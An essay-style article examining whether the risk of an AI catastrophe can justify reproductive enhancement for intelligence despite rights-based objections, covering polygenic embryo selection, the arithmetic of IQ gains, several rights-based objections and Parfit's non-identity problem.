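# Can uncertain estimates of AI catastrophe override rights-based objections to reproductive enhancement?

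## The argument from AI risk to reproductive enhancement

Reproductive enhancement means choosing or changing a future child's genes to raise a trait, in this case intelligence, above what it would otherwise be. Parents might want this for the child's own sake, but some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that advanced AI may destroy humanity and that more intelligent people would have a better chance of preventing this, so humanity should bring such people into existence. Critics reply that this would infringe the rights of the child, prospective parents or third parties. The argument from AI risk is the claim that the chance of preventing an AI catastrophe justifies reproductive enhancement despite such objections.

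Clinics today can do far less than the argument's proponents have in mind, so an assessment has to begin with the technology.

### The technologies in late 2026

In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body (in vitro fertilisation, or IVF), takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A company then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which is a weighted sum over many genetic variants, each with a tiny statistical association with the trait. The parents choose the embryo whose score they prefer, and the clinic implants it without changing its genes.

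Companies already sell polygenic embryo selection. The American firm Genomic Prediction announced the first baby from it in 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, and claimed to forecast conditions from diabetes to schizophrenia. City News Service's *Super babies?* describes a competitor, Orchid, that also presents its test as a way to reduce the risk of disease. Two other firms also predict intelligence. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) lists height, longevity and IQ among the traits for which Herasight screens. Herasight's *ImputePGTA* announced a method that rebuilds each embryo's genome from the parents' full sequences and a routine chromosome test, so that couples can get Herasight's IQ predictions through their local clinic. Nucleus Genomics, whose backers include Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, released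 new models under the name Vitruvian in September 2026, including one for intelligence. The market remains small. City News Service reports that a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection costs $50,000 to $200,000, and cites an estimate of some hundreds of children worldwide in 2025.

Germline editing changes DNA in an embryo, egg or sperm, so the change can pass to descendants. The technique is experimental. Undark (2026) reports that expert bodies have largely judged the science too immature for use, and starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in the United States and many other countries. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first edited babies in 2018, served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*.

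Several start-ups are working on editing all the same. Preventive, whose backers include OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has raised about $30 million, according to Business Standard (2025). A journalist said on the radio station KQED that the company had told reporters it targets only hereditary disease and will not bring a baby to term until preclinical research shows the technique is safe. Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, names a second firm, Origin Genomics. A third, Bootstrap Bio, is interested in desirable traits as well as inherited disease, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). Intelligence would be hard for any of them to change, because it depends on thousands of genetic variants and editing a handful would make almost no difference.

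The remaining technique, in vitro gametogenesis, would grow eggs or sperm from stem cells, which scientists can make from ordinary body cells. Conception, another company that Altman backs, is in the early stages of trying to turn blood cells into human eggs. The technique matters for enhancement because it could give parents more embryos. An IVF cycle yields few, and SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* points out that even an accurate score achieves little when parents have few embryos to choose from.

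### How much selection can gain

A short formula gives the average gain from embryo selection:

gain = (expected best of *n* draws) × (within-family correlation of score and trait) × (spread among siblings)

The first factor is how far the highest of the ten scores lies above their mean, which averages 1.54 standard deviations if scores follow a bell curve. The second is the correlation between score and intelligence. At a correlation of 0.2, an embryo that scores 1.54 standard deviations above the mean will on average be only 0.31 above it in intelligence. The third converts the result into IQ points. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population but about 11 within a family, because siblings resemble one another. At a correlation of 0.2, picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos therefore yields an average gain of 1.54 × 0.2 × 11, or about 3.4 points, over picking one at random.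 A correlation of 0.4 yields about 6.8.

The relevant correlation is the one within families, because parents choose among siblings. Among unrelated people, a score also picks up differences between families, such as ancestry and the environment that parents provide, which are the same for all of one couple's embryos. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in a long-running British twin study, in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*. They tested how well the difference between fraternal twins' polygenic scores predicted the difference in their test results. Fraternal twins are as genetically similar as ordinary siblings. For general cognitive ability, the coefficient was 0.12 in childhood and 0.15 in early adulthood, compared with 0.20 and 0.30 among unrelated people. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore slightly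 high for scores based on published data.

The higher figure, 0.4, is close to what Nucleus claims. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) summarises the company's white paper, according to which the score accounts for about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. The square root of 0.19 is about 0.44, and with that value the formula gives a little over 7 points for ten embryos, which matches the white paper's figure. The 14 points in the company's publicity are the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten. Parents who used no test would get an average embryo, so choosing the highest-scoring one gains them only half that gap.

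There are reasons to seek outside confirmation of the 0.44 figure. Part of it comes from an adjustment for the unreliability of the short reasoning test the company used to check its score. Error in a test weakens its correlations, and dividing by the square root of the test's reliability corrects for this. At a reliability of 0.6, a raw correlation of 0.34 becomes 0.44. The adjustment is defensible because parents care about ability and not about one test, but the result then depends on the reliability estimate, and the twin coefficients are not corrected in this way. The siblings in the check were also all of European ancestry, and such companies have little obligation to disclose the studies behind their services, according to Live Science (2026).

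In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine judged polygenic embryo screening "nascent and unproven" and advised against clinical use. In September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The watchdog's objection is compatible with a real average gain, because a score that leaves 81% of the variance between siblings unexplained will often rank the wrong embryo first but still do better than chance across many families.

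The table applies the formula to several correlations. The column for a thousand embryos shows what a supply of eggs from stem cells might add.

| Within-family correlation | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (Lin and colleagues, early adulthood) | 1.9 points | 2.5 points | 5.3 points |
| 0.2 | 2.6 points | 3.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 0.4 | 5.1 points | 6.8 points | 14.3 points |
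| 1.0 (a perfect score) | 12.8 points | 16.9 points | 35.7 points |

All these values hold only if the chosen embryo leads to a birth. Many transfers fail, and the parents then use their second-choice embryo, so real gains are lower.

Proponents of the argument want much larger gains. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, is about making many people who are very good at solving difficult problems, whom he calls "supergeniuses". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose version of the argument is discussed below, speak of people a step or two beyond Einstein. IQ tests measure such high ability poorly, but an IQ of 160, four standard deviations above average, can serve as a conservative proxy. A child of average parents would need a gain of 60 points to reach it. Selecting among ten embryos offers about 7 points on the company's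 figures, and would offer 17 even if the polygenic score predicted IQ perfectly.

A small average gain has a larger effect at the top of the distribution. Suppose that a thousand couples from the general population each chose the best of ten embryos using a predictor with a correlation of 0.4. About four of their children would have an IQ above 145, instead of the one expected by chance. But to produce a generation of supergeniuses, scientists would need to make hundreds of correct edits in one cell, or run several generations of selection in the laboratory by growing new eggs and sperm from the best embryos of each round. Nobody can do either in humans today. The argument from AI risk is therefore mostly about technology that does not yet exist, and it bears more directly on research than on anything clinics now sell.

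### Who makes the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known proponents of the claim that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they start from the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. They think it can be solved in principle, but not by today's researchers, who cannot reliably tell a real solution from a mistake that looks like one. They suggest that people somewhat more able than Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to notice and correct their own reasoning errors, and would also share the ordinary human motives that an AI system may lack.

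Yudkowsky and Soares say governments must first shut down frontier AI development, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against the AI companies. They also say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and recommend it as one option among several that deserve more investment. They discuss the ethics only briefly, granting that creating a team of engineered geniuses raises practical and ethical issues. Unless another solution looks about as promising, they want these issues "weighed against the cost of letting superintelligence kill us all", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.

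In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment for about a decade, gives several reasons to think that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce existential risk from AI. One is a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. Another is that building an AI that benefits people takes more understanding than building one that wreaks havoc, so extra intelligence should favour building the beneficial kind. He presents these as opening arguments and invites replies.

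In *New cause area*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, he recommends "reprogenetics", his term for technology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. His own motive is AI risk, but he wants a "motivational firewall" between that motive and the practice, so that nobody uses a supposed benefit to humanity to press or coerce people into reproductive choices. He holds that the technology can be good for parents and children regardless of AI risk. If he is right, enhancement overrides nobody's rights, so AI risk doesn't have to be weighed against them and is only a reason to hurry.

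### The argument in numbered premises

Neither text sets out a formal argument. A reconstruction that meets the rights-based objections directly would run as follows:

1. An existential catastrophe from AI is likely enough to count as a grave danger.
2. People with enhanced intelligence would lower the probability of that catastrophe.
3. No gentler measure would lower it as much.
4. The rights at stake in enhancement give way to a danger of this size.
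5. Therefore reproductive enhancement is permissible.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world in which machines permanently hold all power. A right is a person's claim on how others act. For example, if a woman has a right to refuse an operation, her doctors have a duty not to operate without her consent. To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate it is to do so without sufficient justification. Many rights come with constraints, which are moral rules against types of act that hold even when breaking them would do more good. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs.

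Premise 1 depends on a disputed forecast. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and experts who know the same facts give very different estimates. For Yudkowsky and Soares, if enhancement can help only after governments have halted AI development, premise 1 has to refer to the danger that remains after the halt, which is that the halt breaks down or that someone eventually builds a superintelligence without knowing how to align it. A high estimate of the danger from today's unchecked race does not measure that remaining danger.

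Disagreement over premise 2 is about causes, both biological (whether anyone can produce such people, and when) and behavioral (whether they would work on preventing the catastrophe or on building the AI). A person can accept a very high probability of catastrophe and still reject this premise. The argument depends on the risk reduction, meaning the fall in probability that enhancement itself would cause. Benson-Tilsen's own rough guess is that this would be about one percentage point if the technology arrives in 40 years instead of 50.

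Premise 3 depends on how reproductive enhancement compares with other policies. A treaty against building superintelligence, more alignment research, or drugs and devices for consenting adults would burden reproductive rights less or not at all. One commenter on *New cause area* proposed removing lead from children's surroundings, which he thought could raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen liked the idea but replied that lead can be removed only once, and that he wanted more people of very high ability. Measures that burden rights less therefore compete well if the aim is to raise average intelligence, but few of them compete at all if the aim requires supergeniuses.

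Better forecasts cannot settle the dispute over premise 4, because it is moral and legal. People who regard the relevant rights as absolute will reject the premise however likely a catastrophe is. If a large enough harm can override those rights, proponents of that view must still say how large, and whether a small chance of averting an enormous harm is enough.

### Four acts that the conclusion might cover

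The word "permissible" in the conclusion leaves open which actions are permissible and who may take them. A state can permit enhancement, fund it, pressure people to use it, or force them to, and different rights are at stake in each case.

Permitting reproductive enhancement means letting willing parents use what willing clinics offer. The parents' freedom is then a reason in favour of enhancement, while the objections concern the child, who cannot consent, and people whom a market in traits might demean or leave behind. Funding enhancement means spending public or charitable money on research or treatment. This leaves parents equally free, but taxpayers may object to the purpose, and a subsidy can express a public judgement about which children are worth having. Both texts call for more research funding.

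Pressing covers bonuses, campaigns, and benefits that depend on the choice. Parents' freedom now counts against the intervention rather than for it, because someone else is trying to steer their decision toward an end they may not share. Funding can easily become pressing. Another commenter on *New cause area* suggested that a charity could offer the cognitive upgrade free of charge only to parents who also accepted a "moral" upgrade for the child, and admitted that this raised the question of who defines moral improvement. Compelling means the state forces people to conceive through IVF, to implant a particular embryo, or not to have children any other way. This brings the argument into conflict with bodily integrity and the freedom to decide whether and how to have a child.

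Evidence that would justify the mildest of these acts may fall far short of justifying the harshest. But the acts that burden rights least may produce few enhanced people. At present prices, permission alone has produced hundreds of selected children, most in wealthy families, and nothing obliges them to work on AI safety. An advocate who needs thousands of exceptional researchers by a deadline has a motive to move from permission to subsidy, and then to pressure.

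## The rights that are said to stand in the way

According to premise 4 of the argument from AI risk, a danger as great as an AI catastrophe overrides the rights at stake in reproductive enhancement. The premise matters only where enhancement infringes a right.

Two cases help test each objection. In the first, a couple already having IVF buy intelligence scores for their ten embryos and implant the one with the highest score. In the second, the state pressures couples to do this by paying them a bonus, or orders them to do it.

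### The child's right to an open future

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed this right in 1980 while writing about schooling, not genetics. According to *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth*, he was responding to *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court exempted Amish children from a compulsory schooling law. Feinberg thought the Amish were severely narrowing their children's choice of life and career.

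Feinberg starts with rights that only adults can exercise, such as the right to choose a religion. A child cannot use such a right yet, but other people can violate it in advance. For example, cutting off a two-month-old baby's legs would violate her future right to walk down the pavement. Feinberg calls these claims rights-in-trust, and together they make up the right to an open future. The child holds this right mainly against her parents and the state, who must not settle important choices that will be hers to make as an adult.

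Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), distinguishes three readings of how many options parents must leave a child: as many as feasible (strong), a reasonable range (moderate), or only the capacity to choose for herself (weak). He argues that Feinberg's method leads to the strong reading, which is untenable. Suppose a mother takes a better job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but offers no music lessons and one fewer foreign language. She has closed off some of his options, but it is hard to believe that she has violated his rights. The moderate reading avoids this result, but someone then has to decide which options a child is owed, because the right itself does not specify them. *No right to an open future* concludes that no such distinct right exists, and that the justified claims made in its name rest on the child's interests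 or on less disputed rights.

Even if the moderate reading is correct, the couple with ten embryos do not infringe the right. They change no gene, so their child has every option she would have had if a doctor had picked the same embryo at random. Higher intelligence may also widen her choices. Pugh (2014), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that an enhancement can open more life plans than it blocks, but adds that having more options does not always make a person more autonomous, because she may have lost the one she wanted. For example, an edit could raise a child's intelligence but leave her infertile. *Is selecting better than modifying* adds that editing is irreversible, and Feinberg wanted irreversible decisions to wait until the child could make them. But the decision whether to edit an embryo cannot wait that long, and leaving its genes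 alone is just as irreversible.

A state bonus or order does not close off the child's options either, but the government might do so later. A government that wants AI safety researchers gains little from gifted children who become composers, so it would have a motive to steer their schooling and careers. Fixing a child's occupation in advance would infringe the right on any reading that protects a range of options, whether or not anyone had selected her as an embryo.

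### Habermas on the designed person

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes a different objection in *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, from his book *The Future of Human Nature*. Defenders of enhancement ask why parents may hire tutors, or even give a short child growth hormones, but may not choose genes. Habermas answers that parents bring up a child by communicating with her. Even if this communication is one-sided at first, their expectations are connected with reasons that she can later dispute, and she can break away. Parents who choose her genes also have expectations, but she cannot answer back because the choice is already part of her body.

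Habermas thinks that designing a person's genes threatens her freedom, because she remains tied to the plan behind them even if she rejects it, and may not see herself as the sole author of her life. He also thinks it threatens her equality. Children outgrow their dependence on their parents' authority, and people at the bottom of a social order can in principle rise, but a designed person can never change places with her designer. He holds that law and morality rest on people recognising one another as equals, so he regards this permanent dependence as a threat to both. He makes an exception for preventing extreme evils such as severe disease, because we may presume that the future person would consent.

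*Existentialism and My 'Postwolf' Dachshund* asks why one may presume a child's consent to a cure but not to an enhancement that would help the child flourish. It adds that parents routinely decide on schooling, religion and medical treatment, sometimes against the child's wishes, without anyone imagining that the child consented. Pugh finds a tension in Habermas's position, because if a person needs an origin that nobody controlled to see herself as free, gene therapy would deprive her of it too.

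The comparison with schooling partly answers Habermas, though less fully than its defenders suppose. A daughter can refuse to become a mathematician whether her talent came from lessons or from an edited gene, so she can contest the expectation in both cases. She can't undo the talent, but she can't undo her first five years either. Habermas's remaining point is that she took some part in her upbringing but none in the choice of her genes.

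Habermas himself doubts how much this would trouble people, and allows that they might get used to it and stop minding. He holds that a child who adopts her parents' aims as her own would lose no freedom. In a 2002 postscript, he also concedes that genetic intervention would not harm the rights of any existing person. He worries instead that a future person might find it harder to see herself as autonomous and equal, and so to make full use of her rights. This is a serious objection, but on his own account it does not identify a right that the parents infringe.

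The worry is slight for the couple in the clinic. Chance produced all ten genomes, and the parents picked one using a score that leaves most of the variation between siblings unexplained. Selecting for general intelligence also doesn't commit a child to a particular career. Habermas is still uneasy about selection because only the parents set the criteria, but a child with hundreds of edits would be much closer to the designed person he describes.

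Habermas is firmer about the state. He rejects the idea that a democratic vote could make enhancement legitimate, because a binding collective goal, beyond preventing evils that everyone agrees on, would intrude on citizens' private autonomy. A proponent of the argument from AI risk could answer that extinction is such an evil, and that the child would want to avoid it too. But the consent that Habermas presumes is a patient's consent to being spared her own suffering, which does not easily extend to being made useful to everyone else.

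### Exposure to untested procedures

The child also has a claim not to be the means by which doctors find out whether a procedure is safe. Researchers ordinarily test new treatments on people who agree to take part, and include those who cannot agree only if the risk is very small or the patient stands to benefit enough. The claim binds clinicians and parents, along with anyone who funds or orders the procedure. (Whether a child can complain of the act that made her exist is a separate puzzle.)

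Using germline editing for enhancement now would infringe this claim. An error in an edited embryo could harm the child for life, and she could pass it on. Defenders of editing can fairly say that every treatment, including IVF, has had a first patient. That argument is persuasive where editing would spare a child a fatal disease, but much weaker where a healthy embryo would face the same danger for a higher IQ. The claim loses force as evidence of safety accumulates, so it is a reason to delay editing rather than forbid it permanently.

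The untested part of embryo selection is mainly the prediction. *Foretelling the Future* describes polygenic screening as still experimental, with most of the data coming from models rather than births. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, warns that parents may form false expectations and treat the child as an object, and advises policymakers to consider prohibiting the practice, with a possible later exception for serious late-onset diseases. But if the score were worthless, a couple already undergoing IVF would in effect get a random embryo and exaggerated hopes. Those hopes could make them worse parents, but that does not show that choosing the embryo infringed a right. A fertile couple who used IVF only to get the score would have more to justify, because they would add whatever risks IVF carries.

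### Women's bodily integrity

To produce embryos for testing, a woman injects hormones for about ten days so that many eggs ripen at once. A doctor then removes the eggs with a needle passed through the wall of the vagina. The hormones can overstimulate the ovaries, occasionally badly enough to put her in hospital. One round often yields fewer than ten usable embryos, so she may have to repeat the process.

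Her right to bodily integrity forbids anyone, including her partner and the state, to do this to her without her consent. It is the least controversial right in the dispute. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) takes it as a starting assumption, even though it leaves parents with far fewer rights over their children than most people think they have. The right belongs to the woman, not the couple. If she agrees to the treatment, selecting among the ten embryos does not infringe it.

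Payment is harder to judge. A modest bonus leaves her free to refuse, but her consent means much less if her housing or her existing children's benefits depend on the choice. The American legal scholar John Robertson, the best-known defender of parents' freedom to choose, saw a need to check for such pressure. University of Virginia School of Law's *Custom-made Kids Likely in the Future, Robertson Predicts* reports that he expected nobody to investigate parents' motives for screening, except to confirm that a third party such as an insurer was not pushing it. A government offering bonuses is also such a third party.

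An order to undergo egg retrieval or to implant a particular embryo infringes the right outright. The fact that some states require vaccination to protect other people is an argument for overriding the right, but it does not show that the order leaves the right intact. A pregnancy is also a far greater imposition than an injection. *Opening Pandora's box* describes a strong parental duty to ensure that a child has the best life possible, but for cases where the intervention carries no risk to the mother or the fetus. Eggs grown from blood cells would spare women the retrieval, but a woman would still have to carry the embryo.

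### Contempt for disabled people

Many disabled people and their advocates object that selecting against a disability expresses a low opinion of those who live with it. According to Boardman (2022), Allen Buchanan named this the expressivist objection in 1996, and Erik Parens and Adrienne Asch developed it in 2000 as a criticism of prenatal testing. When parents select for intelligence, people with intellectual disabilities have the most reason to feel insulted. They could invoke a right to equal respect, which binds their fellow citizens and, more strictly, public institutions.

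An insult does not always infringe a right, so the objection must also show that this one does. *Expecting Equality* describes one route, through harm. A message that life with a condition is not worth living can distress people who have that condition and strengthen the attitude that their lives are not worth saving or extending. *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection* describes another route, based on relational egalitarianism, the view that equality chiefly means people relating to one another as equals. On that view, a negative judgement can itself wrong someone by lowering her standing, although the article acknowledges that this explanation has important limits.

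A woman who takes folic acid during pregnancy to prevent spina bifida does not insult people who have the condition. The comparison with embryo selection is imperfect, because the vitamin protects one child whereas selection replaces one possible child with another. But it shows that people can want to avoid a condition without despising anyone. The couple in the clinic may not be avoiding a disability at all, since all ten embryos could fall within the normal range of intelligence. Their choice is private, they may have many motives for it, and it is hard to see how it infringes a stranger's rights.

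A government acts on behalf of all its citizens, including those with intellectual disabilities. If it paid parents to choose the embryo with the highest intelligence score, it would officially rank possible citizens by intelligence. Ordering parents to make that choice would do so more harshly. Both policies plausibly infringe the right to equal respect. General funding for IVF does not, but a subsidy reserved for intelligence testing is similar to paying for high scores.

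### The genome as a common heritage

Some opponents of germline editing argue that the human genome belongs to everyone, so no parent or scientist may alter it. They can appeal to UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997), but Article 1 calls the genome the heritage of humanity only "in a symbolic sense", which weakens the claim. A draft from the previous year, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Protection for genome near* (1996), had called the genome "a fundamental component of the common heritage of humanity" without that qualification. The declaration is not a binding treaty, but UNESCO's members adopted it unanimously and in doing so made what UNESCO describes as a moral commitment.

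The idea that the human genome is the common heritage of humanity gives a right to humanity as a whole and places the duty on states. It is much less clear what the idea forbids. In the law of the sea, where common heritage has a settled meaning, it prevents any state from claiming the deep seabed and requires all to share the benefits. The equivalent for the genome would be a rule against owning genes, which would restrict patents but not parents' reproductive choices. If the idea required humanity to keep its genome unchanged, ordinary reproduction would breach it, because every child is born with new mutations.

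The couple choosing among ten embryos select only from variants that natural conception could have produced, so they do not infringe Article 1, and neither does a state that orders the selection. Article 2 gives stronger grounds for complaint against the state. It grants everyone respect for their dignity and rights whatever their genetic characteristics, and rules out reducing individuals to those characteristics. It would be hard to reconcile Article 2 with a government that paid or compelled parents according to an embryo's score and later treated the child as the return on its investment.

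### The parents' procreative liberty

Prospective parents have a right to decide whether and how to have children. Robertson (2012) argues that this right extends to genetic selection because what people can learn about their prospective children, or change in them, may affect whether they are willing to have any. The right applies to the state in particular, which may not ban or penalise reproductive choices without a strong justification.

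A ban on intelligence scores for embryos would infringe procreative liberty only if that right is fairly broad, whereas a ban on IVF or on having children would infringe it on any reading. Robertson's test is whether the knowledge or technique will determine if the parents go ahead with having a child. The couple with ten embryos would probably have a child with or without the scores, so by this test the ban would barely affect their freedom to reproduce. It would restrict their control over which child they have, and Robertson treats it as an open question whether that control is an essential part of reproductive freedom. Defenders of a broad right can point out that Americans already choose sperm donors for their traits without official limits.

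Reproductive liberty also protects people from enhancement they do not want, since it includes the freedom to have no children and to conceive without a clinic. A state that orders couples to select embryos infringes this liberty at least as clearly as a state that forbids it.

Robertson's right protects against interference, so a government does not infringe it by refusing to pay for IVF. *Free to Decide* defends a positive right to reproductive choice, meaning a claim to assistance, and applies it to genetic selection as well as to IVF for infertility. Under such a right, parents could be owed public funding.

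### A reason to choose the best child

Savulescu (2001), in *Procreative beneficence*, argues that couples should use this freedom to pick, out of all their possible children, the one whose life is likely to go best on the evidence they have. If several are tied for best, they may pick any of those. He uses intelligence as an example. In Motherboard's *Bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues for engineering babies*, he describes a couple with ten embryos, who in his view should test them for general intelligence, among other traits.

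In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, Sparrow (2007) objects that Savulescu confuses having a reason with having an obligation, since parents may have some reason to want the best for their children without being obliged to produce the best child possible. Later versions of the principle are worded more cautiously. Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, speak of a "significant moral reason", although their title keeps the word "obligation". Critics also dispute whether intelligence makes a life go better. *Procreative beneficence, intelligence, and the optimisation problem* argues that it probably does, in reply to two philosophers who thought Savulescu had not shown it. The principle also depends on the quality of the information. *Polygenic risk score for embryo selection*, which Savulescu co-wrote in 2022, judged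 the scores "not ready for prime time".

Procreative beneficence does not give anyone a right. Parents who ignore it do not violate anyone's right to have been selected, and a state that appeals to it cannot claim to be enforcing a right. The principle also concerns the child's own well-being. A child selected for extraordinary ability because humanity needs such people may not be the child with the best prospects for her own life, and in that case the principle counts against the argument from AI risk.

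### Which acts infringe which rights

The couple who freely choose among their ten embryos do not seem to infringe any of these rights. The argument from AI risk therefore has no right to override here, and the case for letting them choose does not depend on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Premise 4 is needed to justify germline editing before it is safe, and to justify pressure or compulsion by the state.

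| Right or claim | Holder | Who is bound | Acts that infringe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open future | The child | Parents and the state | Neither selection nor a bonus for it; fixing her career in advance, or an edit that removes important options |
| Standing as an equal (Habermas) | The future person | Parents and the state | None directly; the risk to her self-understanding grows with heavy editing and with state goals |
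| Not to be exposed to untested procedures | The child | Clinicians, parents, and whoever funds or orders the procedure | Germline editing for enhancement at present |
| Bodily integrity | The woman who provides the eggs or carries the child | Everyone | Compelling; pressing, if she cannot afford to refuse |
| Equal respect | Disabled people | Chiefly the state | Compelling and pressing; possibly funding reserved for intelligence scores |
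| Genome as heritage (Article 1) | Humanity | States | None of the four acts, if they involve only selection; doubtful for editing |
| Not to be reduced to one's genes (Article 2) | Everyone | States | Compelling or pressing according to an embryo's score |
| Procreative liberty | Prospective parents | Chiefly the state | Banning IVF or compelling its use; banning intelligence scores, if the right is broad |

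## Whether embryo selection can wrong the child it brings about

Several of the rights cited against enhancement belong to the child, including her right not to be used to test an unproven procedure. But if her parents had picked a different embryo, she would not exist. If her life is good, it is hard to see what complaint she could have about being selected. If she has none, there is no right of hers for the risk of an AI catastrophe to override.

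### Parfit's non-identity problem

Philosophers call this puzzle the non-identity problem, a name that comes from Derek Parfit. In "The Non-Identity Problem", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a woman with an untreatable condition that will disable any child she conceives now but always disappears within two months. If she conceives at once, her child will have a disability and a life that is still clearly worth living. If she waits, she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm, without the disability. Most people think she should wait. But waiting would not be better for the child she would have now, because he would never be born. This rules out the natural explanation that she should wait for her child's sake.

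The reasoning has three premises:

1. An act wrongs a person only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. If the parents had acted differently, this child would never have existed.
3. If her life is worth living, existing is not worse for her than never existing.
4. Therefore the parents' act did not wrong her.

Parfit still thinks the woman should wait, so he looks for an objection that does not depend on what she does to her actual child. He suggests that if the same number of people would live either way, the better outcome is the one in which people's lives go better, even if they are different people. This objection is impersonal, meaning that it concerns how well things go overall and gives no particular person a grievance.

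Premise 2 is easier to defend for embryo selection than for the woman who waits. Parfit had to argue that a child conceived more than a month later would have been someone else, whereas a couple with ten embryos already has ten separate unions of egg and sperm. If they implant one embryo this year and another in two years, they will have two different children. Wolf, in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, still rejects the premise. He thinks our criteria for who someone would have been are too vague for such fine distinctions, and that the same child can be born impaired or healthy.

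Parents do talk as Wolf suggests when they say that testing gave "our child" a better start. Parfit had already shown that such talk is ambiguous, using the example of a general who always makes his side the winning side. The general might do this by winning battles, or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. Parents who pick a different embryo improve their child's prospects only in the second way, by changing which child they have.

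Premise 3 allows for lives so miserable that they are worse than nothing, but selecting for intelligence is unlikely to produce such lives. A more realistic worry is that the variants behind a high intelligence score also raise the risk of some illness, since many genes affect more than one trait (pleiotropy).

Suppose a couple has ten embryos and implants the one with the highest score. Its genetic variants give it a 6% lifetime risk of severe mental illness, compared with 2% for each of the other nine. (The figures are invented.) The child, Nora, is clever and enjoys her life, but she falls ill at thirty. She cannot say that her parents should have given her the 2% risk, because choosing another embryo would have produced a different child.

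### Selecting an embryo and editing one

Editing can put Nora in a different position. Suppose her parents had only one embryo and would have implanted it anyway, but a clinic edited it for intelligence, which raised her risk of illness from 2% to 6%. Without the edit, Nora would still have existed, with a third of the risk. If a hundred families did the same, about four more of their children would fall ill than without the edits.

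McMahan and Savulescu (2023), in *Reasons and Reproduction*, illustrate this contrast with a case involving artistic creativity and bipolar disorder. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that the same genes contribute to both. One couple chooses an embryo disposed to both traits over an embryo disposed to neither. Another couple edits their only embryo to make the child more creative. If both children end up severely ill and hardly creative, both couples have decided badly, but only the edited child can say that her parents could have had her without the illness.

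A similar trade-off may already exist. He Jiankui disabled the CCR5 gene to protect twin girls from HIV, but according to *He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment and the non-identity problem*, studies have linked a deficiency in that gene to a higher risk of West Nile infection and severe flu.

An edit is identity-preserving if the same person would have been born without it, and identity-changing if someone else, or nobody, would have been. An edit can change identity by altering the embryo so much that a different person develops from it. McMahan and Savulescu think that changing an embryo's sex might do this and that slightly changing its eye colour would not, but they admit that they have no general theory of where the line falls. Raising intelligence substantially would take hundreds of edits, which is still far fewer than the number of differences between two siblings' genomes.

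Sparrow (2021), in *Human germline genome editing*, gives a more practical reason to think that editing will change who is born. Editing tools do not work reliably in every cell, so an edited embryo can be a mosaic of changed and unchanged cells. The tools can also damage other parts of the genome. A clinic will therefore edit several embryos, test them, and implant the one that turned out best. Editing eggs or sperm beforehand does not avoid the need to choose among embryos. Scientists cannot check an egg or sperm without destroying it, so they would have to test the resulting embryos.

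Sparrow adds that a couple who want an enhanced child will usually decide to have one before they have any embryos. Without that decision, they would have conceived at another time, perhaps without IVF, and a different child would have been born. He allows a possible exception if scientists edit a line of stem cells and move a nucleus from it into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed, since all the embryos made this way could be genetically identical. Otherwise, he concludes that editing in the foreseeable future will neither harm nor benefit the child on Parfit's account of harm.

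Douglas and Devolder (2021), in *Gene Editing, Identity and Benefit*, reach a narrower and surprising conclusion, that editing is more likely to benefit the child when the disorder is trivial. They ask what the parents would have done with the embryo if they had not edited it. In their example, a couple edit cystic fibrosis out of their only embryo, which becomes a boy called Larry. If the couple had decided against editing at the last moment, they would probably have discarded the embryo and tried again, so the edit did not save Larry from living with the disease. If the embryo had carried only Gilbert's syndrome, a mild and usually symptomless liver condition, they would probably have implanted it unedited, so editing would probably have spared the child the condition.

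Enhancement resembles the Gilbert's syndrome case, because few couples with one healthy embryo would discard it for having an average intelligence score. By Douglas and Devolder's test, enhancement could therefore preserve identity where curing a grave disease would not. Sparrow's point about timing still applies to couples who start IVF in order to enhance, but not to infertile couples who are already in treatment and accept editing as an extra.

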